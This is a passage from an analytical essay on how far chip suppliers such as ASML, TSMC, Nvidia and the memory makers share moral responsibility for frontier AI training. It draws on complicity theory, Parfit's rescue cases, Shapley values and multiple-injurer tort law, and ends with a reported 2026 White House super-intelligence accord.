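- Whether ASML is above TSMC overall depends only on how the measures rank those two.
- No single measure always decides.

This argument is less conclusive than it looks, because Arrow's theorem applies to rankings and the measures may contain more information than a ranking does. If necessity and sufficiency are both probabilities, we can take a weighted average. With the figures in the earlier table and equal weights, ASML's machines score 62.5 per cent and the cluster 57.5. But if necessity has 40 per cent of the weight, ASML's machines score 56 and the cluster 65. So we can get an overall ranking, but only by choosing weights that we can't derive from how the firms made the chips.

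If the argument does work, it may also undermine comparisons of responsibility. Baron and colleagues deny this, because we don't usually combine legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility into one. But moral responsibility alone varies along the three dimensions that Kaiserman distinguishes, so there may be no fact about whether ASML is more responsible overall than Nvidia. In that case, neither has a percentage of the responsibility.

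Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, defend degrees of causation on different grounds. Baron and colleagues suspect that people who give middling answers to questions about causes are just unsure whether something was a cause. Illari and colleagues reply that in one of the experiments at issue, some participants were completely confident that something was a weak cause. They also argue that scientists need degrees to choose among many causes. For example, a person with diabetes whose blood sugar has fallen too low needs to know whether exercise or insulin contributed more. This doesn't require a single correct measure, because different measures can be useful for different purposes.

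Yet Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility. This is a serious problem for both kinds of share. Full responsibility avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on degrees of causation, but it gains no direct support from this point. Even if each supplier either is a cause or isn't, one supplier may still be more responsible than another for reasons unrelated to how much it caused.

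### A formula for complicity

The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer an account of such reasons in their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*. It concerns people who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits, which is the suppliers' position if the AI company's training is the wrong. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, their formula is

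blameworthiness = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on whether it acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing and knew the act was wrong. *B* is how bad the main wrong is. *C* is the contribution, including how central it was, how close it was to the wrong and how easy it was to reverse. *S* is how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

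Because *R* multiplies both terms, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an *R* of 0 and deserves no blame, despite contributing to the robbery. A contributor with no shared purpose can still be blameworthy, since only the second term becomes zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that *B* is 1. If ASML has an *R* of 0.5, a *C* of 0.9 and an *S* of 0, its score is 0.45. If Nvidia has an *R* of 0.8, a *C* of 0.6 and an *S* of 0.3, its score is 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72. Nvidia is then more blameworthy, although ASML contributes more. These scores aren't shares, because they don't have to add up to a fixed total, and one supplier's score doesn't change when another joins the list.

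The formula works better as a list of what matters than as a calculation. Its second term omits *B*, so sharing a purpose adds the same amount of blame whether the wrong is a petty theft or a massacre. The formula also gives a positive score to someone who shares the purpose but contributes nothing, so it makes sense only for people who have contributed. Finally, *C* combines several measures of contribution into one number, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

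Lepora and Goodin offer a more useful definition, on which a contribution is essential if it is necessary for the wrong in "every suitably nearby possible world", meaning every way things could easily have gone. It is *potentially* essential if it is necessary along some paths to the wrong but not others. A back-up assassin's contribution is potentially essential because the first assassin might have missed. So is the contribution of a memory maker with two competitors, because both competitors might have failed. ASML's contribution is essential unless a rival could easily have developed EUV machines. Deciding whether one could have requires the same guess about history as deciding whether ASML was replaceable.

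Contributors also differ from *co-principals*, whose acts are part of the wrong itself. In the summary's examples, a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm contributes to its later misuse, while consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime are co-principals. ASML is more like the researcher. A designer that helped a customer plan a particular training run would be closer to the consultants. Google is a principal when it trains a model on its own TPUs.

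### Deciders and implementers

People do seem to take such roles into account. In the oil-spill experiment by Gantman and colleagues, participants had to divide 100 per cent of the blame among three companies. On average, they gave about 44 per cent to the company that made the decisions, 32 per cent to the one that installed the rig and 22 per cent to the rig's owner. They also thought that the deciding company had intended the environmental harm more than the others had (51 out of 100, against 38 and 35), even though the spill was an accident.

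Two further experiments used a story about a company whose new programme would raise profits and affect the environment as a side effect. The chairman decided to go ahead, and the vice-president planned and implemented the programme. Some participants read that it harmed the environment and others that it helped. The researchers averaged ratings of intent and of blame or praise into a responsibility score out of 100:

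| | Environment harmed | Environment helped |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman (56 participants) | 78 | 44 |
| Vice-president (56 participants) | 77 | 75 |
| Chairman (164 participants) | 73 | 29 |
| Vice-president (164 participants) | 64 | 54 |

The chairman got much more blame for harm than praise for help, while the gap was much smaller for the vice-president. Earlier researchers attributed the chairman's gap to people judging him in moral terms, so Gantman and colleagues infer that people see implementers less as moral agents. But when the environment was harmed, the vice-president was blamed almost as much as the chairman in the smaller experiment and only nine points less in the larger one. So these results are poor evidence that implementing someone else's harmful decision greatly reduces one's responsibility.

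The smaller experiment also left open whether the programme had been the vice-president's idea, an ambiguity the larger one corrected. In all three experiments the harm was an accident or a side effect, and the researchers didn't test whether people were responding to the decider's greater power.

TSMC resembles the vice-president in that it manufactures what Nvidia designed. But it isn't Nvidia's subordinate, and it decides for itself whether to accept the order. Every supplier decides on its own sales, even if only the AI company decides to train.

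### How the stages differ

Knowledge, control, benefit and shared purpose give a different picture of the four stages from the one that replaceability gives:

| Stage | Knowledge of the use | Control over the use | Benefit from AI | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | General: the machines make many kinds of chip | Little once a machine is installed, apart from servicing | Indirect, through chipmakers' orders | Weak |
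| Fabrication | Specific: the foundry makes each chip to a known design | Can refuse a particular design | Direct, but alongside phones and PCs | Weak to moderate |
| Design | Specific: the designer intends the chip for AI | Can choose customers | Direct | Strong, especially if the designer trains models itself |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fairly specific: the memory has few other uses | Can refuse orders, but sells to designers | Direct | Moderate |

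These are rough judgements about typical firms. The second column covers only what a supplier knows about how its product is used, not what it knows about the danger.

Control also depends on timing. Before a sale, ASML can refuse to deliver a machine, but it can't easily let TSMC use that machine for phone chips and not for accelerators. TSMC faces that choice with every order. ASML could therefore have stopped more than TSMC could, but only by also stopping a great many harmless chips, which is a reason to blame it less for not doing so.

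Benefit is the weakest of the four grounds. A firm can profit from a wrong it had no part in, as a landowner might if frontier training raised the price of data centre sites. Profit seems more relevant to who should pay compensation than to who is to blame. It can also reveal a motive, but a firm that profits more has more to lose by refusing to sell, and under Friedenberg and Halpern's formula, blame falls as the cost of refusing rises. Large profits from a wrongful sale would then help to excuse it, which would be odd.

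Suppliers at different stages differ most clearly in how far they share the purpose of training AI models. Nvidia designs accelerators so that customers can train models, whereas ASML would have much the same reason to build its machines if people used advanced chips only in phones. If responsibility depends on shared purpose, ASML is among the least responsible suppliers even though it is the hardest to replace, and chip designers are among the most responsible even though they have competitors.

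Differences within a stage can be just as large. Google and AMD both design accelerators, but Google also trains frontier models. Even a carefully calculated figure for "accelerator design" as a whole would hide that difference.

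## What a supplier should count when it decides whether to supply

Even if no one can calculate how much ASML is to blame for its past sales, ASML still has to decide whether to make the next one. For that, it needs to know what would happen if it sold and if it refused. It doesn't need to know its share of the harm, and thinking in shares can lead it to the wrong choice.

### Two rescue missions

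Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a mission that will save a hundred people only if all four available rescuers join. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and, working alone, save fifty other people. On what Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view, each rescuer who joins does a quarter of the good, equivalent to saving 25 lives, so this rescuer should go elsewhere. But the hundred would then die, and joining would have saved fifty more people overall.

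Irreplaceable suppliers face the reverse of this case. Suppose ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and SK Hynix are all irreplaceable and, to keep the numbers simple, that a training run would certainly kill 100 people. ASML can refuse to sell its machines, or it can sell them and give the profit to a charity that will save 50 lives. Refusing would prevent all 100 deaths, so it is better than selling by 50 lives. If ASML counted only a quarter of the deaths, selling would seem better by 25.

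In Parfit's other rescue mission, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. Five of us could go, but I could instead save ten people somewhere else, and the other four would still save the miners. If all five of us go to the shaft, my share of the hundred lives is 20, which is more than ten, so on the share-of-the-total view I should go. The ten people then die, and my going saves no additional miners.

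Suppose Samsung has an idle factory and would certainly supply the memory if SK Hynix refused. Suppose also that SK Hynix would use its profit to save ten people and Samsung would not. The hundred deaths will happen either way, so SK Hynix saves ten lives by selling. If it counted a quarter of the deaths as its own, it would weigh 25 deaths against the ten lives saved and refuse to sell, and the ten would die as well.

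We could try to repair the share-of-the-total view by also counting how my joining changes the other rescuers' shares. In the miners' case, I get a share of 20 lives, but the other four rescuers' shares fall from 25 to 20 each. My contribution is then 20 − (4 × 5) = 0, and I should save the ten. When all four rescuers are necessary, my share is 25 and my joining gives the other three 75 in total, so my contribution is 25 + 75 = 100. These answers are right, but each of the four now counts as saving all hundred people, so the lives are no longer divided into shares. Parfit instead uses a simpler rule, that the act which benefits people most is the one whose consequence is that people are benefited most, even if other people's acts are also among the causes.

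When replacement is uncertain, the invented replaceability figures used earlier (0.1 for ASML, 0.2 for TSMC, 0.8 for Nvidia and 0.9 for SK Hynix) imply that ASML would save an expected 90 lives by refusing, TSMC 80, Nvidia 20 and SK Hynix 10. These expected savings can add up to 200, more than the 100 lives at stake, because each is a separate estimate of what one company could achieve by refusing.

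Parfit's rule seems to let suppliers sell whenever others would replace them. He saw the problem in the case of two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. By his rule, neither shooter harms the victim. Parfit keeps the rule but adds that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Three memory makers can therefore act wrongly by selling, even if each knows that the other two will sell.

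This addition requires a rule for choosing which set of suppliers matters. Parfit chooses the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Taken literally, this rule clears the three memory makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, because ASML could have prevented the training alone and is therefore the smallest group. It would be better to count any group that could have prevented the harm together, but only if every member took part. ASML meets this test alone, and the memory makers meet it as a group because all three could have prevented the training together, but no two of them could have.

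### Who saved the boy?

People still disagree about whether those who act together should divide the credit or blame. The philosopher Leif Wenar objected to William MacAskill's claim that a donor who pays for bed nets can save a child's life. Wenar asked whether the donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy when other people invented the nets and his mother chose to use one. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) replies that Parfit settled the matter in 1984. It gives the example of paying $100 to have a person or a robot deliver life-saving medicine. If people who act together must share the credit, paying the robot does twice as much good, because a robot takes no share. Dividing blame the same way would make a sale by ASML twice as harmful if its customer's factory ran without people.

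One reader answered that Wenar was discussing how to assign credit, while Parfit was discussing how to choose. This seems right, so the rescue cases show that ASML shouldn't consider its share of the harm when it decides whether to sell, but not that dividing the blame equally afterwards is wrong. Such a division does need some purpose other than guiding that decision.

In a harder case from the essay, each of the four rescuers could save fifty people alone, for a total of 200, but together they save only 100. If the others would give up the mission once I left, 200 people would survive, so I should leave. If the others would turn up whatever I did, my joining would save 100 people and my leaving would save 50, so I should join. (The essay gives these last two figures as 200 and 100, apparently by mistake.) The essay concludes that every supposed counterexample fails once we think carefully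 about what the others would do.

That is too optimistic, because if all four expect the others to turn up regardless, each is right to join, and together they save a hundred fewer people than they could have. Each has correctly worked out what to do given what the others will do, but none has asked what the four of them should do together. Sempere's donors Alice and Bob, who could each claim all the good done by a project that needed them both, had the same problem. Memory makers also have it when each reasons that refusing alone would achieve nothing.

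### Gains and harms on the same basis

Suppliers and their customers also gain from frontier training, and a firm can go wrong by counting the harm one way and the gains another. In an invented example, the expected harm to outsiders is 100, measured in the same unit as the firms' gains. Suppose for now that gains can make up for harm, and that each firm supplies if its own gain is at least as large as the harm it counts.

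Suppose all four firms are necessary and each counts a share, with the shares adding up to 100. A project goes ahead only if every firm's gain is at least as large as its share, so the firms will never go ahead with one whose gains to them total less than 100. If the gains are 20, 20, 25 and 30, for example, they total 95. With equal shares of 25, the first two firms refuse, and one refusal would be enough to stop the project. Changing the shares only changes who refuses. With shares of 20, 20, 25 and 35, the fourth firm refuses instead.

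Shares are less reliable at letting good projects through. If four firms gain 10, 50, 50 and 50, the total is 160, but the first firm refuses because its gain is less than its share of 25. The others would have to pay it at least 15 more. In a supply chain they could do this through prices, since the firms or their customers already pay each other.

Now suppose that each of the four firms gains 40, so the total is again 160, and each weighs the whole harm of 100 against only its own gain. All four refuse, although supplying would have done 60 more good than harm. Parfit's rule compares *all* the benefits and losses that would follow from an act, which is easy to miss for someone who has just learned from him not to divide the harm. A necessary firm that refuses prevents everyone's gains as well as the whole harm, so it should compare the 100 with the total of 160, not just with its own 40.

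When firms are redundant, counting only a share of the harm can also allow a project that does more harm than good. Suppose either of two foundries could make all the wafers for a project that would cause a harm of 100. The first foundry would gain 60 from supplying, the second would gain 30, and nobody else would gain anything. Each counts half the harm, which is 50. The second refuses because it would gain less than 50, but the first supplies because it would gain more. The full harm of 100 then occurs for a gain of 60.

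| Firms | Gains | Harm each firm counts | Decision | Net result | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four necessary | 20, 20, 25, 30 | 25 | Two refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Four necessary | 40 each | 100 | All refuse | 0 | +60 |
| Two redundant foundries | 60, 30 | 50 | The first supplies | −40 | 0 |

A firm must therefore count harms and gains on the same basis. It can compare the total harm that depends on its decision with the total gains that depend on it. If it instead compares its share of the harm with its own gain, all the firms' shares must add up to the actual harm, just as their gains add up to the total gain. The first foundry broke this condition by counting a harm of 50 when it was the only supplier and the harm was 100.

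Counting this way also changes what a firm can conclude when another firm would probably supply in its place. Suppose the harm is 100 and the gains total 60, so the project makes things worse by 40. Suppose also that if SK Hynix refuses, there is an 80 per cent chance that Samsung will replace it and earn the same profit. Refusing then has a 20 per cent chance of preventing the loss of 40, so it is worth 8 in expectation. That still favours refusing, unless refusing causes some other loss of more than 8 that Samsung's profit doesn't offset. Likely replacement makes refusing less valuable, but it makes supplying the better choice only if there is such a loss or the replacement would do more harm.

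### Two polluters and a river

Economists who study accidents with several injurers have reached a closely related result. In an example from *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021), two firms can pollute a river. If one does, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1, and each firm would have to pay 49 to avoid polluting. It would be best if neither polluted, since that would cost 98 in total and save fish worth 100.

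Suppose the law makes each firm pay only for the fish that would have lived but for its own pollution. If both pollute, each pays for 100 − 70 = 30 fish. Paying 30 is cheaper than spending 49 to stop, so neither has a reason to stop. The victim loses 100 but receives only 60. If neither pollutes, neither has a reason to start, because the first to start would owe 70. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the good outcome is always stable in this sense. Lando and Schweizer added that a bad outcome can be stable too, when the injurers' separate contributions add up to less than the total harm. Redundant suppliers are an extreme example, because each one's separate contribution is zero.

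The remedy is the compensation principle. If the injurers' payments cover the victim's whole loss, whatever combination of acts they choose, every stable outcome is efficient. The Shapley value meets this condition. A polluter adds 70 dead fish if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 50, and it will spend 49 to avoid a bill of 50. The same rule corrects the first foundry's mistake. Once the second foundry has refused, the first is the only injurer and its Shapley value is 100, so it refuses too.

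This supports using shares that add up, but only for deciding how much each firm should pay. The theorem also applies to negligence, under which a firm that acts with due care owes nothing. A court therefore has to compare total harm with total cost to work out which acts were worthwhile before it can charge anyone.

Dividing responsibility into shares works much worse when any one firm could prevent the harm with a precaution. In *Tortfest*, Dillbary (2013) gives the standard example of four bystanders, each of whom could spare a victim a $100 loss by spending $60. If the law divides the loss equally, each bystander expects to pay $25, so none spends the $60. Four necessary chip suppliers would reason the same way about a safeguard that any one of them could build into its product. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) likewise argues that proportional liability can lead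 injurers to act strategically in ways that make society worse off.

The legal scholars Cooter and Porat propose the opposite rule. Each participant would be liable for *all* the excessive harm that everyone causes, meaning the harm above the level that would be best overall. Everyone then has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, and if they all do, nobody owes anything. This rule is consistent with the case in which four firms each counted the whole harm and wrongly refused. A firm bears the burden of its own precautions, but its refusal also deprives the other firms of their gains. And if those gains made the training worthwhile, none of the harm would be excessive.

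### Gains to some, risks to others

So far the arithmetic has treated a profit for Nvidia and a danger to a stranger as entries in one account. Dillbary takes this approach further than most. In one of his examples, factories on a river would destroy a lake worth $800, and each would earn $300. One factory would do more harm than good, and so would two, but three would earn $900 and could pay for the lake. He concludes that an activity we should condemn in one wrongdoer can become desirable when many join in. (His own table shows that the three would do better still, by $350, if they shared the cost of a $450 filter.)

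Dillbary adds the condition that the victim is compensated. Without it, the conclusion would be that a group may destroy something of yours as long as enough people profit from it. An $800 payment can leave the owner of a lake no worse off, but no payment can do that for people who die in a catastrophe. If the catastrophe kills enough people, there may be nobody left to pay or to sue.

In *One by One*, Steuwer argues that the separateness of persons, the fact that you and I lead different lives, shows something fundamental about morality. Many philosophers who share this thought would refuse to add up gains and losses across people. Suppose frontier training adds two percentage points to everyone's risk of death. Someone who gets nothing from it has a serious complaint, and small gains to several million shareholders do not answer it. A defender of adding up can reply that one may care about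 each person separately, regret every loss, and still choose what is better for more people. But this reply does not easily justify imposing the risk on people who have not agreed to it.

The objection changes what suppliers should count, but they must still count it consistently. If profits cannot justify a risk of death, every supplier should leave them out. Benefits to the people at risk, such as better medicine, might still count. If they do, every necessary supplier must count them in full, because any one supplier's refusal would prevent all of these benefits.

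The objection also matters less for a supplier that already accepts the assumption behind the question, that frontier training wrongly imposes the risk. That supplier has already concluded that the gains don't justify the training, so it doesn't need to add them up. It still has to judge how much refusing would achieve.

### Four vetoes

A necessary supplier can stop the training without anyone's help, like the soldier whose single refusal stopped the weapon from firing. Large shared problems rarely give one party this power. A country that cuts its own emissions does little about climate change unless others do the same, so it can plausibly say that it is waiting for them. AI companies argue similarly. *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (Yglesias, 2022) explains that if the more careful laboratories adopted burdensome precautions, a less responsible one would be more likely to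 win the race. ASML can't say this about its own sales, because no competitor is ready to sell the machines it withholds.

When four suppliers each have a veto, each may also be tempted to wait for another to use theirs. Each can truthfully say that the other three could also have stopped the training. According to Dillbary, earlier scholars thought the law should deal with reluctant bystanders by singling out one of them, usually the one who could help most easily, though an arbitrary criterion such as height would also work. That may be sensible for a legislature, but a supplier making its own decision should count the other vetoes only if someone is going to use them. If no one is, its own refusal would prevent as much as it would if no one else had a veto.

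The memory makers can stop the training only by acting together, although a single refusal would reduce the number of accelerators as long as memory is what limits their production. An agreement among competitors to withhold supply could break competition law.

Yglesias was interested in ASML as a point of control for governments, but governments also limit what ASML can achieve by refusing to supply. A state that can forbid a company to export its machines may also be able to order it to keep selling them, or take over its factories. Governments have a motive to do so. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that President Trump said at the White House in September 2026, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." If ASML expected a government to force the sale, refusing might only delay the supply. It would still have a reason to refuse, because supplying under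 an order is less fully its own act than supplying by choice.

A supplier's veto may also be temporary. If a rival eventually sells EUV machines, ASML's refusal helps only as far as people can use the delay to reduce the harm. Suppose a rival would need ten years, and safety research during that time would reduce the expected harm from 100 units to 70. Refusing would then prevent 30 of the 100 units. But if the rival's customers were so much less careful than ASML's that the expected harm rose to 120 despite the research, refusing would increase it by 20. Nobody can estimate these figures with much confidence.

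The most serious limit on ASML's veto is that it would also stop the much larger supply of chips for other uses. Suppose frontier training brings gains of 95 and a harm of 100, while the other chips bring gains of 70 and no harm. If ASML stopped all production, it would prevent the harm of 100 but lose gains of 165. TSMC could refuse only accelerator orders, which would prevent the same harm but lose gains of 95. So TSMC should refuse and ASML should not, even though ASML is harder to replace. Memory makers could be just as selective, because HBM has few other uses, but they would have to act together. Among the real companies, TSMC probably comes closest to a veto that is both effective and selective.

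### What hardware firms have accepted

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Of the four leading accelerator designers, Google and Nvidia signed. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. No company that specializes in lithography, contract chipmaking or memory signed.

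The accord asks each company to set up four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee. The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it morally binding and its text leaves open that governments might later make it law.

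The accord's most important sentence for suppliers, as IANS quotes it, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* describes the commitments as applying to AI developers. Nvidia's signature therefore doesn't obviously commit it to anything about who buys its accelerators or what those buyers train. The reported terms don't require any company to refuse a sale, and the accord shouldn't be read as an admission by the hardware industry that it shares responsibility for frontier training.

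Short of a veto, Nvidia could sell accelerators for frontier training only to companies that accept outside audits. Suppose this condition would cost Nvidia and everyone else a total of 15 in lost business and reduce the expected harm from 100 to 60. If Nvidia counted only a quarter of that reduction, it would see a benefit of 10 and decide against the condition, even though the full benefit of 40 is well worth 15. This assumes that customers who refused the audits couldn't buy from AMD instead, so the condition would work much better if TSMC imposed it on both designers.
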